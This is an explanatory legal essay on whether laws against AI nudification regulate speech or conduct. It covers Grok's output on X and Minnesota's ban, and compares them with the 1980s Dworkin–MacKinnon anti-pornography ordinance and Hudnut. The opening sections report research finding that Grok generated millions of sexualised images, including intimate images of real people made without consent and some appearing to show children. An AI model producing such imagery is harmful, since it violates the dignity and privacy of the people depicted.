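# Harmful Generated Imagery: Speech or Conduct, and Who Should Be Liable

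## The question, the people involved and the legal terms

Generated imagery is pictures or video that an AI model creates or alters at a user's request. The legal fight over it centres on nudification, which means altering or generating an image so that a real, identifiable person realistically appears undressed. If that person did not consent, the result is a non-consensual intimate image, a wider term for any sexual or nude image of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, made or shared without their consent. American legislatures have passed laws against such images and, in Minnesota's case, against the tools that make them. Opponents object that these laws restrict speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. Defenders answer that the laws regulate conduct, much as a law against stalking does. In the 1980s and 1990s, American feminists,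 judges and philosophers disagreed in similar terms about whether pornography was speech, an act of discrimination, or both.

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a fully clothed colleague to an image service that a company hosts on its own servers. He asks for a nude version, gets it within seconds and sends it to several coworkers.

The man is the user, the person who asks the model for the image. The deployer is whoever offers him the model, as an app, a website or a feature inside a larger service. The developer is whoever trained the model and released it. One firm can be both deployer and developer. In the case that has drawn the most attention, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was both, because it made the chatbot Grok and owned X, the social network where Grok answered users' requests in public.

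Changing a single fact can remove some of the people involved. If the man keeps the picture to himself, the coworkers never see it, and any legal wrong has to be in making it. If he asked for a nude of an invented woman, no real person can say that the picture is of her. If he runs the model on his own computer, there is no deployer to sue, only the man and a developer who may have released the model long before and never heard of him.

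The original story also contains several acts: the request, the generation of the picture, its delivery to the man, his message to the coworkers, and the company's earlier decision to offer a service that undresses people. A statute can apply to any of them, so the answer to "speech or conduct?" may differ between the message and the service.

The example resembles a real case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises the testimony of three women who told a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had nudified photographs of them and of dozens of others. One of them missed two months of work. Another does not know where the images are, so she expects to have to disclose them whenever she applies for a job, and for her the difference between making an image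 and sharing it is hard to see.

### How much of it there is

The figure repeated most often in the Minnesota dispute is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children, in the first 11 days of its image-editing feature on X. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center studied the period from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, when Grok made 4.6 million images on X. Its researchers drew 20,000 of these at random and used an AI tool to classify them, which marked 12,995, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. A second search, using AI and manual review, found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Scaling those shares up to the total gave 3,002,712 and 23,338.

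The estimate of 3 million comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so chance alone leaves it anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The greater uncertainty is about what the Center was counting. Its definition of "sexualised" included any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, so ordinary bikini pictures qualified. The Center acknowledges that, because its researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original was already sexual, or whether anyone had consented. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual intimate images among them is unknown.

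Two other counts from the same weeks make the order of magnitude believable. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of Grok's images, with a selection checked by hand. It estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 41 per cent of everything it posted in that time. This share is lower than the Center's, but the reporters counted only women and meant the estimate to be conservative. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. It also found that when people called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5 per cent of the time. This is only indirect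 evidence about consent, because the figure covers every kind of request, including plain questions.

X restricted the feature in stages during January, and by the middle of the month the share of images with minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The best measurement of what Grok still produced after that comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. That is 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed, or 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the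 picture.

The fall from 65 per cent to 3 per cent is due partly to the restrictions and partly to a stricter definition. Fontana and colleagues required a real person and an explicit request, while the Center required only a revealing picture. Even so, they could not establish consent in any single case, because the way a stranger words a request is only a proxy for consent. Three of them separately labelled the same 200 conversations and agreed substantially but not fully, differing over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it counted as intimate. A court applying a nudification statute would have to settle the same two points.

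Fontana and colleagues also describe a change in how the abuse happens. Making and sharing such a picture used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it. On X, Grok's reply is a public post, so making the image and sharing it are a single act. The man in the example made a second decision when he messaged his coworkers, which a user of Grok on X did not have to make.

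### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

American free-speech law treats pictures as speech, along with some conduct that expresses an idea. Speech is covered if free-speech rules apply to it at all, and protected if those rules defeat the law restricting it. Emails in which two firms fix prices consist only of words but are not covered, so courts punish the firms without testing antitrust law against the First Amendment.

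Threats, obscenity and child pornography are covered by the First Amendment but unprotected. Governments may ban them for what they express or show, but some First Amendment limits still apply. The standard example comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992): a government may single out threats of violence against the president for punishment, but it may not punish only those threats that mention his policy on aid to inner cities. Confusingly, judges also call speech "protected" whenever it falls outside the unprotected categories, even if the law that restricts it is upheld.

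A content-based law applies because of what an expression says or shows. A ban on sending realistic fake nudes looks content-based, since someone has to look at the picture to tell whether a message breaks the law. A content-neutral rule might instead limit the size of attachments. States sometimes argue that a law's purpose matters more than its wording, and the Supreme Court has accepted that a rule can require some reading of the speech and still be neutral. Viewpoint discrimination, a worse fault, means favouring one opinion on a subject over another, as in a law that bans nudified pictures mocking a governor but allows those that flatter her.

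Courts then apply one of three tests:

- Rational basis review, for laws that restrict no speech, or restrict it only in passing: the law needs a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and nearly always passes.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for content-neutral laws that burden speech: the state must have a substantial interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It need not choose the gentlest method available.
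- Strict scrutiny, for most content-based laws: a compelling interest, pursued by narrowly tailored means. If a less restrictive law would work as well, the state loses.

A challenger can attack a law as applied to himself or bring a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid as written. Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger ordinarily has to show that the law has no valid application. The bar is lower in speech cases, where *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires him to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. A ban on all realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, for instance, would cover the man in the example, sexual images of real children and perhaps a political satirist. In a facial challenge, the court would weigh the satirist's picture against all the others, while in an as-applied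 challenge he would have to defend only his own.

### Four possible answers

A court that faces the man's picture, or the service that made it, can come out in four places.

1. The law regulates conduct that free-speech rules do not reach. This is easiest to argue about the service. In a 2024 case about tools for breaking copyright locks, a federal appeals court compared selling them to selling lock picks, and Minnesota's lawyers have borrowed the comparison.
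2. The picture is covered speech in an unprotected category. If the colleague were 17, it would very probably belong here, as child pornography.
3. The picture is protected in the judges' looser sense, but the law passes scrutiny and stands. In *State v. Casillas* (2020) the Minnesota Supreme Court took this route for real intimate images that someone shares without consent. It declined to put them in an unprotected category and upheld the state's law under strict scrutiny.
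4. The picture is protected in the full sense, and the law falls. The picture need not be admirable for this to happen. The legislature may simply have written the law too broadly.

Lawyers use these labels loosely. In the xAI litigation, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites *Casillas* for the proposition that such images are "constitutionally unprotected", which is the second answer, but the court in that case gave the third. The defendant loses under either answer, but the next legislature to write such a law needs to know whether the law must be narrowly tailored.

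### What turns on the answer

The choice of test often decides the case, as *Chiles v. Salazar* showed in 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued. Two lower courts treated the ban as a rule of professional conduct and upheld it under rational basis review, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now*. On 31 March the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one and sent the case back for strict scrutiny. It rejected the claim that the law burdened speech only incidentally, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). SCOTUSblog reported that the Court strongly hinted the ban would fail. *Chiles* does not settle the cases about images, because Colorado's law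 took sides on a contested subject and a nudification ban has no such obvious slant. But it does make it harder to argue that a law regulates only conduct when the law depends on the content of what someone expresses.

The answer also affects how much fault a law must require. If offering the service is conduct, a legislature has wide room to impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. It has less room when the law punishes speech, even unprotected speech. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that child pornography is unprotected, but it still required some element of knowledge for criminal punishment.

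Fault in turn affects who can be sued. The man knows what he asked for. The deployer may know only that some fraction of its users ask for such things, and the developer may know even less. Strict scrutiny also favors holding the man liable, because a court has to ask whether pursuing people like him would work as well as restricting the tool. xAI has argued that existing laws are sufficient, while Minnesota replies that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. Section 230, a separate federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it also matters who legally created the picture.

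No court has yet chosen among the four answers for a nudification tool. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court paused the law on 2 October in one sentence, without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

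## The ordinance that defined pornography as sex discrimination

In October 1983 Minneapolis was considering a zoning rule that would confine pornography shops to certain areas. Activists had failed to dislodge a cluster of the shops on Lake Street, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minneapolis Anti-pornography Ordinance*. The writer Andrea Dworkin and the law professor Catharine MacKinnon, who were teaching a course on pornography at the University of Minnesota, opposed the rule at a committee hearing. Dworkin said the committee should be asking whom the material hurt. MacKinnon suggested using civil rights law instead of zoning, and the council hired them both to write the ordinance.

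Their text added pornography to the practices banned by the city's civil rights code, such as refusing someone a job or a home because of race or sex. The council passed it on 30 December 1983, and Mayor Donald Fraser vetoed it six days later. In July 1984 he vetoed an amended version on the day it passed. By then Indianapolis had enacted its own version, which Mayor William Hudnut signed on 1 May. Booksellers and publishers sued within hours, and at least half a dozen other cities looked likely to pass similar laws, according to Media Coalition's *U.S. Judge Strikes Down Feminist Pornography Law in Indianapolis*, an account by one of the groups behind the suit. Federal courts blocked the Indianapolis law before it took effect and held it unconstitutional, mainly because it restricted sexual material based on the view of women it presented.

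Attempts elsewhere also failed. In December 1984, Suffolk County, New York, voted nine to eight against a bill modelled on the ordinance. Voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned one down in 1985, with 42 per cent in favour. Voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved one in 1988, but a federal court struck it down.

### The definition

The Indianapolis ordinance defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women", in pictures or in words. The material also had to have at least one of six features. It had to present women:

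- as sexual objects who enjoy pain or humiliation;
- as sexual objects who take pleasure in being raped;
- tied up, mutilated, bruised or hurt, or broken up into body parts;
- penetrated by objects or animals;
- degraded, injured or tortured in a context that makes this sexual;
- as objects for domination, conquest or use, or in postures of servility, submission or display.

The original Minneapolis text listed nine features, including women shown as "whores by nature". Both versions also covered men, children or transsexuals (the ordinance's word) used in the place of women.

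Explicit sex alone was therefore not pornography under the ordinance. Margaret Baldwin, who had helped with research for the ordinance as a law student, explained in *The Sexuality of Inequality* (1984) that the definition left out sex education and erotica based on equality. Whether explicit material counted as pornography then depended largely on the word "subordination", which Baldwin conceded had no legal definition yet. She suggested that courts borrow one from race cases such as *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on interracial marriage as a measure to maintain white supremacy.

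"Sexually explicit" was hardly better defined. The first Indianapolis text defined it as real or simulated intercourse, or uncovered genitals, buttocks or anus. The council deleted that definition in June 1984 and did not replace it, as Frank Easterbrook (1985) noted in the appeals court's opinion. Baldwin disliked lists of body parts because in some bondage photographs the ropes cover everything a list would name.

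### Four claims

The ordinance did not ban pornography outright. It gave people a right to bring a claim over four practices.

| Claim | Who could bring it | Against whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | Any woman, on behalf of women; a man or transsexual only if injured as women are | Producers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors | An order to stop; in Indianapolis, damages if the defendant had reason to know what the material was |
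| Coercion into a performance | Anyone coerced, intimidated or tricked into performing | Makers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors | Damages, and removal of the result from public view |
| Forcing pornography on a person | Anyone subjected to it at work, in education, at home or in public | Whoever did it, and the institution | Damages |
| Assault caused by pornography | Anyone whose injury specific pornography directly caused | The attacker, and the makers, distributors, sellers and exhibitors | Damages, and an order against further sale |

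The trafficking claim was by far the broadest. A woman could bring it without showing that she had seen the material or that anyone had used it against her. Baldwin explained that the provision was aimed at the harm done by pornography's mere availability. Libraries could keep the material for study, even on open shelves, but could not put it on special display.

The coercion claim had the longest text, because the drafters expected defendants to say that the woman had agreed. Their model case was Linda Marchiano, the "Linda Lovelace" of the film *Deep Throat*, who said she had been held captive and beaten while making it. Viewers took the film as proof that she had wanted to be in it. According to Baldwin, she was the only witness at the Minneapolis hearings who felt she had to submit lie detector results. So the ordinance listed 13 facts that a defendant could not rely on, among them that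 the woman had been a prostitute, had signed a contract, had taken payment or had shown no resistance. In Minneapolis these facts could not defeat a claim "without more", which left room to prove that the woman had really consented. The Indianapolis text dropped those two words and said only that the facts were no defence.

The ordinance never defined "forcing", so the claim for forcing pornography on someone, which sounds like the narrowest, could apply more broadly than it seems. Easterbrook pointed out that, by MacKinnon's own account, it covered medical students shown pornography in class and language students given it to translate.

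In Minneapolis, not knowing that the material was pornography was no defence to any of the four claims, so liability was strict on that point. In Indianapolis, a claimant seeking damages for trafficking had to prove that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the material was pornography. Easterbrook read the same requirement into assault claims against sellers, exhibitors and distributors, but not against authors. Indianapolis also gave traffickers a complete defence if the material had only the sixth feature, which concerned domination and display. Supporters called this the "Playboy exception". Baldwin thought that nothing in the evidence justified it and that the council had included it for political reasons.

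Under the Indianapolis ordinance, a claimant would first go to the city's equal opportunity office. Trial judge Sarah Evans Barker quoted the procedure in *American Booksellers Ass'n, Inc. v. Hudnut* (1984). Staff investigated the complaint and tried to settle it. If they could not, a committee could hold a public hearing and order the defendant to stop or to compensate the claimant. In trafficking cases, the city's board then had to take its decision to court for a full second hearing, and nobody could obtain an injunction until the court had finished. A bookseller would have kept selling in the meantime, while facing a damages claim.

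### Why not use obscenity law?

States already had laws against obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient (roughly, a morbid or shameful) interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. These laws normally make distributing obscene work a crime, as Reason's *Porn Busters* (1985) noted when contrasting them with the Indianapolis measure. Police and prosecutors decide whom to charge, and the laws give a woman hurt in the making of a film no right to sue.

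Dworkin and MacKinnon wanted to give women harmed by pornography a civil claim. Their ordinance carried no criminal penalty, and a claimant had to prove only that her account was more likely true than not, the ordinary civil standard. It did not matter whether the material offended anyone or had artistic value. MacKinnon asked why a work's other merits should count if a woman had been subjected in it.

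Baldwin's deeper reason was that the defenders and critics of obscenity law were both arguing about the consumer's state of mind. In her account, the defenders were moralists, who thought explicit material corrupted its readers, and the critics were sexual liberationists, who thought it did them no harm or even some good. Neither side asked what happened to the women in the pictures, or to the women who lived with the men who bought them. On this view, obscenity law could ban a tender love scene that a jury found indecent and permit a rape scene in a novel of literary merit.

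### What the hearings could show

The Minneapolis council heard two days of testimony on 12 and 13 December 1983. One woman described how her husband read to her from *Penthouse* and similar magazines to persuade her that what he wanted was normal, and how she came to feel suicidal. An apprentice plumber found three walls of the lunch hut covered in magazine pictures. When she took them down, the men put them back and boycotted her, and somebody smashed in her car door. A Native American woman testified that two white men, while attacking her, shouted the name of a video game about raping Indian women. Staff from shelters and sexual assault centres said that they regularly met women whose abusers had copied what they saw in pornography.

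The second body of evidence was experimental. Baldwin reported that in one study, men's scores for sexual callousness towards women doubled after they watched six hours of nonviolent pornography over six weeks. The psychologist Edward Donnerstein reported that men who had watched films such as *Debbie Does Dallas* for two weeks saw less than half as much injury to a rape victim as men who had not. *Pornography as Defamation and Discrimination* (MacKinnon, 1991) also cited a correlation between increases in reported rape and increases in sales of men's magazines.

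These findings do not support all four claims equally. The testimony is good evidence that particular men used particular material to coerce particular women, which is what the coercion, forcing and assault claims required a claimant to prove. It does not show how often this happens, or whether the same men would have been violent anyway. The experiments measured attitudes after exposure, such as whether a man thought a rape victim was hardly hurt, but not whether he went on to commit rape. The correlation could have other causes, including changes in how many women reported rapes. Easterbrook called the studies hard to interpret and noted that national commissions in the United States, Britain and Canada had found no demonstrable direct link between obscenity and rape. He still accepted the council's findings, because judges defer to legislatures on disputed facts.

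MacKinnon answered that the ordinance did not depend on a general causal law. She claimed that rape sometimes happens only because of pornography, and that a woman who can prove this in her own case should be able to sue. This is a fair defence of the assault claim, but it does little for the trafficking claim, under which a woman who had suffered nothing in particular could sue over a magazine that had played no part in any known assault. The trafficking claim depends on showing that pornography injures women as a group, so it needs strong general evidence. Dworkin did not see this as a problem. The Harvard Crimson's *Dworkin Urges Support for Anti Porn Bill* (1985) quoted her telling a crowd of 200 during the Cambridge campaign that the victims were the "empirical proof".

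### MacKinnon's argument that pornography is an act

MacKinnon argued that pornography does more than persuade men to think badly of women, so a law against it would not be merely a law against an opinion. She made this argument in *Feminism Unmodified* (1987) and *Only Words* (1993), and most compactly in a lecture on defamation and discrimination, published as an article in 1991.

She starts from the claim that women are unequal as a group. By her figures, the average American woman earned less than two-thirds as much as the average man, and 44 per cent of women reported rape or attempted rape. Civil rights law exists to address such inequalities, and it covers the practices that maintain them as well as the people who intend them.

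MacKinnon argues next that pornography is one of those practices. Making it uses real women, who often have few choices and sometimes none, and a photograph of a bound woman requires a woman to be bound. Using it trains men's sexual responses, because a man who masturbates to a woman's humiliation learns with his body that humiliation is sex. In her account, the harm depends very little on the message, and an orgasm cannot be answered with an argument. She observes that her own lecture contains pornography's whole message about women and causes none of the damage.

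Her last premise comes from discrimination law. "You're fired", "whites only" and "sleep with me and I'll give you an 'A'" are all words, and the law treats them as discriminatory acts or as proof of them. A segregated lunch counter conveyed to black customers that they were inferior, yet courts did not protect it as the owner's opinion. If trafficking in pornography subordinates women as a segregated counter subordinates black people, a law against it regulates a discriminatory practice. A court would then have to weigh the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equality against the First Amendment's protection of speech. In her view, courts had until then considered only speech.

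The part of the argument about production is hard to rebut where women were coerced. Forcing a woman to perform is a crime whether or not it is filmed, and this doesn't depend on any theory of speech. MacKinnon extends the point to all pornography by arguing that women with real alternatives would not be in it, which is much more contestable.

The comparison with "you're fired" is a weak point in the consumption half of the argument. Those words cost a woman her job as soon as her boss says them, because he has the authority to dismiss her. A magazine does not act on women this way. It affects the women who never see it only through the men who do, by shaping what those men want and believe. The research MacKinnon relies on supports that picture, since it mostly measured attitudes, such as whether men thought women enjoyed rape. She can reply that a conditioned sexual response is not a belief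 and that men do not reason their way into it. But the step from arousal to refusing a woman a job, or not believing her in court, seems to need beliefs as well. The philosopher Rae Langton later tried to repair the comparison by asking what sort of authority pornography might have over its audience.

### The Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce

Some of the ordinance's most determined opponents were feminists. The Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce formed in 1984 to fight such laws. In the Indianapolis appeal, Nan Hunter and Sylvia Law wrote a brief for the taskforce, the Women's Legal Defense Fund and 80 individual feminists. When the brief was published, they explained that they had wanted to defeat the ordinance and to show publicly that many feminists opposed it (Hunter and Law 1988, *Brief Amici Curiae of Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce*).

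Their first objection was that the definition was vague. People disagree about which sexual images subordinate women, and feminists disagree about it more than most. The same posture can look like submission to one viewer and enjoyment to another. Easterbrook could not tell whether the ordinance covered *Ulysses* or the *Iliad*. MacKinnon granted that separating talk about inferiority from the imposition of it might be complicated at the edges, but she thought most cases were clear. Her answer works reasonably well for a woman who was forced into a film, because the dispute will be mainly about whether she was forced. It works poorly for a bookseller facing trafficking claims, who has to judge every title in advance and will probably remove the doubtful ones.

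The Taskforce also feared for sexual minorities, because lesbian and feminist writing about sex can be explicit, and some of it deliberately depicts dominance and submission. In reply, MacKinnon cited a young gay man's testimony at the hearings that pornography had taught him to accept a lover's violence as love. She also argued that most so-called lesbian pornography shows what men imagine. Both points may be true, but they don't settle who would have had to answer to the committee. Any woman could bring a trafficking claim, so one woman who disapproved of lesbians could have brought one against a lesbian magazine.

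Both objections reflected a distrust of the state. The Taskforce argued that a law treating women as too fragile for explicit material and men as too weak to resist it repeats an old stereotype and gives a new tool to officials who never cared about equality. The Suffolk County bill seemed to support this argument, since its sponsors promoted it in the name of family values and Christian morality. In defence of the ordinance, Baldwin argued that it gave the power to women and involved no police or prosecutor. MacKinnon added that courts which protect pornography have already taken a side. Yet the Indianapolis text, as Barker quotes it, also allowed members of the city's board and employees of its office to file complaints, so officials did not have to wait for a woman to come forward.

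Canada is sometimes cited as a test of who was right. In 1992 its Supreme Court upheld criminal obscenity law on grounds of harm to women's equality, a ruling MacKinnon supported. A year later, customs officers held copies of one of Dworkin's books. They soon released them, and she and MacKinnon described the detention as a routine inspection. Dworkin had opposed relying on criminal law, so the episode is weak evidence about an ordinance that left enforcement mostly to women with a grievance.

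### Which claim would the colleague have?

If the Indianapolis ordinance had survived, the colleague whose photograph the man nudified would first have to show that the picture is pornography before she could use it. A plain nude may be explicit enough, but the only listed feature it obviously has is the sixth, which includes postures of "display".

The trafficking claim then fails against both the man and the company, because material that has only the sixth feature falls under the Playboy exception, which is a complete defence. Without the exception, trafficking would cover the man, who distributed the picture to his coworkers, and perhaps the company that generated it for him.

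The coercion claim looks closer to the colleague's case. The drafters anticipated that a woman might agree to one use of a performance and then find that someone had turned it into pornography, and they provided that her agreement would not count against her. But the claim still requires that someone coerced or tricked the woman into performing, and the colleague did not perform; she was only photographed with her clothes on.

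The claim for forcing pornography on someone belongs mainly to the coworkers, if he sent them the picture at work and they did not want it. If someone made the colleague look, she could also bring this claim against him and perhaps against their employer. She could not bring it if she only heard about the picture, because the wrong is having to see it.

That leaves assault, which also covers "injury" directly caused by specific pornography. Missing two months of work, as the woman who testified in Minnesota in 2026 did, might count as an injury. But the ordinance titles the claim assault or physical attack, and a court would probably have interpreted "injury" in light of that title.

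None of the four claims made it a wrong to depict a particular woman sexually without her consent. In 1983 the drafters had little reason to include such a claim, because a realistic sexual film or photograph of a woman normally required her to take part. Dworkin and MacKinnon came closer in 1988, when their model ordinance and the Bellingham version added a fifth claim, defamation through pornography, which covered the unauthorised use of a person's name, image or recognisable likeness. Public figures could also bring this claim. The colleague would not need to have performed in pornography or to sue on behalf of women in general. She would still have to prove that the picture subordinated women, which Minnesota's nudification law does not require.

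## Why the courts struck the ordinance down

Indianapolis never enforced its ordinance, so no judge heard a woman's claim under it. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut*, a trial judge struck the ordinance down in 1984, an appeals court upheld that ruling in 1985, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1986. Stronger evidence that pornography harms women might have saved the law under the trial judge's reasoning, but no amount would have been enough under the appeals court's.

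### The trial court's answer to the conduct argument

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties agree on the facts that matter. Barker therefore considered the ordinance, the briefs and the council's findings, but heard no witnesses. The council had found that pornography was a discriminatory practice that denied women equal opportunities and promoted rape, battery and child abuse.

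The city, with MacKinnon's support in the case, made her argument that the ordinance regulated a discriminatory practice and not speech.

Barker rejected this. The trafficking rule applied to producing, selling, exhibiting or distributing words or pictures, and whether someone had broken it depended on how those words or pictures presented women. In her view, the city had relabeled speech it considered harmful as harmful action. A law about what film-makers do to performers would have regulated conduct.

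Barker then held that the city could justify restricting speech only by showing a compelling interest in reducing sex discrimination, and that it had not shown one. The nearest precedent was *Ferber*, in which the Supreme Court had let New York ban child pornography to protect the children in it. Barker thought that adult women, unlike children, could generally protect themselves from taking part. Linda Marchiano's account of her captivity is a counterexample, but it supports a law against coercion much better than a law against every magazine that shows a woman in a submissive pose. Barker also worried that if one group could get an exception to free speech by winning a city council vote, every group that felt injured by what others said about it could ask for its own.

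She also held the ordinance vague, overbroad and a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful.

### Accepting the harm and finding a viewpoint

Easterbrook (1985), in *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*, accepted much more of the city's factual argument. He wrote that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, and that women's lower status leads in turn to lower pay, insults at home and rape on the streets. He said that people take on the beliefs around them without examining them, and gave the example of people who grew up under slavery and rarely questioned it.

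This did not help the city, because Easterbrook refused to weigh the harm against the speech. The ordinance did not cover a film that showed the partners as equals, however graphic it was, but it did cover an equally explicit film in which the woman enjoyed being humiliated, whatever its literary or political value. Easterbrook concluded that the city had established an approved view of women and of how the sexes should relate, and he called this "thought control". The First Amendment lets Nazis march and Klansmen hold rallies, and he saw no reason for a different rule here.

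The third judge on the panel, Luther Swygert, agreed that the ordinance discriminated by viewpoint but called Easterbrook's assertions about how speech conditions people "questionable and broad". Only two of the three judges therefore supported Easterbrook's concession that pornography harms women. The concession was also limited, since he was deferring to the council on disputed evidence.

Easterbrook refused to weigh the arguments for and against the ordinance, which is stricter than the Supreme Court's more recent practice. In *Chiles*, the Court sent a law that took sides on a contested subject back for strict scrutiny. A state can therefore try to justify such a law, although it will usually fail.

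As a fallback, the city argued that pornography was low-value speech, for which the Supreme Court had sometimes allowed special rules, as it had for vulgar language on daytime radio. Easterbrook's better reply was that even these rules may not favor one opinion over another. The broadcasting regulator could keep vulgarity off the air at certain hours, but it could not ban only vulgar descriptions of Republicans. The Supreme Court took a similar position seven years later in *R.A.V.*, for speech that the First Amendment does not protect at all. His other reply was that Indianapolis could not call pornography trivial while blaming it for attitudes "at home and in the legislature". This reply is much weaker, because speech can change many lives and still have no value, as a fraudster's sales pitch may.

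### Is the definition a viewpoint or a description of harm?

The drafters can object that Easterbrook took "subordination" to describe what the material shows, when they meant something the material does. On their reading, a woman would have to prove both that a film lowered women's position and that it had one of the six listed features. A film that showed submission but harmed nobody would stay legal, so liability would depend on the harm and not on the film-maker's opinion.

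The list of features makes this hard to accept. One feature was showing women taking pleasure in being raped, but no feature covered rape as such. Whether a rape scene had that feature depended on whether the victim seemed to enjoy it, which is part of what the scene expresses about rape. An explicit film that urged its audience to take the vote away from women, but whose sex scenes were perfectly equal, would have been lawful however much harm it did. So even if every feature on the list is harmful, the list covers only harm that comes with a particular message.

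Defenders can reasonably answer that many accepted laws do this. Congress banned cigarette advertising from television and radio but left anti-smoking messages alone. It acted because the advertisements sold a dangerous product, not to punish the opinion that smoking is pleasant, and a federal court upheld the ban in 1971. But that ban applied only to advertisements, which have less protection than other speech. The Indianapolis ordinance applied to novels and films, and the booksellers' side pointed to Yeats's poem "Leda and the Swan" as something it might cover. A city that limited such a law to, say, advertising for sex shops would have a much better case, but the law would do very little of what Dworkin and MacKinnon wanted.

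### Don't harassment laws also single out messages?

The apprentice plumber who testified in Minneapolis could probably have sued her employer under federal discrimination law over the pictures in the lunch hut. In 1991 a federal court in Florida held a shipyard liable for harassment, based largely on pictures of naked women around the workplace, and rejected the company's First Amendment defence. The pictures counted against the shipyard because they demeaned women, and posters praising female welders would not have. The ruling raises the question of why Indianapolis could not also impose liability for pictures that demean women.

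The Supreme Court gave the usual explanation in *R.A.V.* of why federal law can prohibit sexual insults at work. The law bans sex discrimination in employment by any means, including refusing promotions, groping and paying women less. Sexual insults that break it are one form of discrimination among many, and the legislature has not singled them out for what they express. The Indianapolis ordinance, by contrast, defined pornography entirely by what words and pictures show.

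The laws are written differently in this respect, but the difficulty remains. A jury deciding whether a workplace is hostile to women still has to consider what the pictures on the wall convey. The other limits on harassment law probably matter more. A harassment claim requires a particular worker, abuse that is severe or constant, and a place she can't leave without losing her income, while the trafficking claim required none of these.

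MacKinnon's comparison works badly for the ordinance's broadest claim but quite well for its claim over forcing pornography on someone at work or school, which is much closer to harassment law.

### Harm that passes through a viewer's mind

In the best-known sentence of his opinion, Easterbrook wrote of lower pay, battery and rape, "All of these unhappy effects depend on mental intermediation." He meant that pornography harms women only by first changing what men think or want. To Easterbrook, this showed pornography's power as speech and did not take it outside the First Amendment. Religions, television, biased reporting and Hitler's speeches also work through people's minds. Congress passed the Sedition Act of 1798 in the sincere belief that disrespect for the government leads to social collapse, and Easterbrook noted that many nations' histories support the belief. American law still protects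 seditious speech unless the danger is grave and imminent.

One of Indianapolis's two replies was MacKinnon's argument that pornography conditions men sexually rather than persuading them. Easterbrook granted that the effect might be substantial, but said that religious ceremonies also condition people, as do teachers through what they leave out of their lessons. If conditioning were enough to justify regulation, he wrote, "that would be the end of freedom of speech".

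The city also replied that nobody can answer pornography with more speech, so the usual hope that truth will prevail does not apply. Easterbrook thought that hope generally well founded but denied that protection for speech depends on it. If a government could ban an idea because the truth had not yet prevailed, it would first have to decide what the truth was. He cited a 1966 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Alabama's ban on election-day editorials, even though nobody would have had time to answer them.

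Easterbrook also answered the claim that pornography is itself the injury. He gave the example of the film *Body Double*, in which an intruder murders a woman with a drill but no one believes that the actress died. A picture of pain need not involve any pain, he said, and a book about slavery "is not itself slavery". This is right about acted films, but it doesn't apply to a film of a woman who was really forced to take part, a case he dealt with separately.

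In *Only Words*, MacKinnon wrote that the argument about power was like saying that the more a libel ruins someone's reputation, the more powerful it is as speech and the more protection it should have. This is a little unfair, because Easterbrook claimed only that harm of this kind is no reason to take protection away, not that protection grows with harm. But her example shows a gap in his argument, because libel also works entirely through the minds of its audience. A lie about a shopkeeper does him no harm until his customers believe it, yet courts award damages for libel, as Easterbrook himself pointed out. He also thought that if a Klan speaker whipped up a crowd that immediately burned down a black neighbour's house, the neighbour could recover damages from the speaker.

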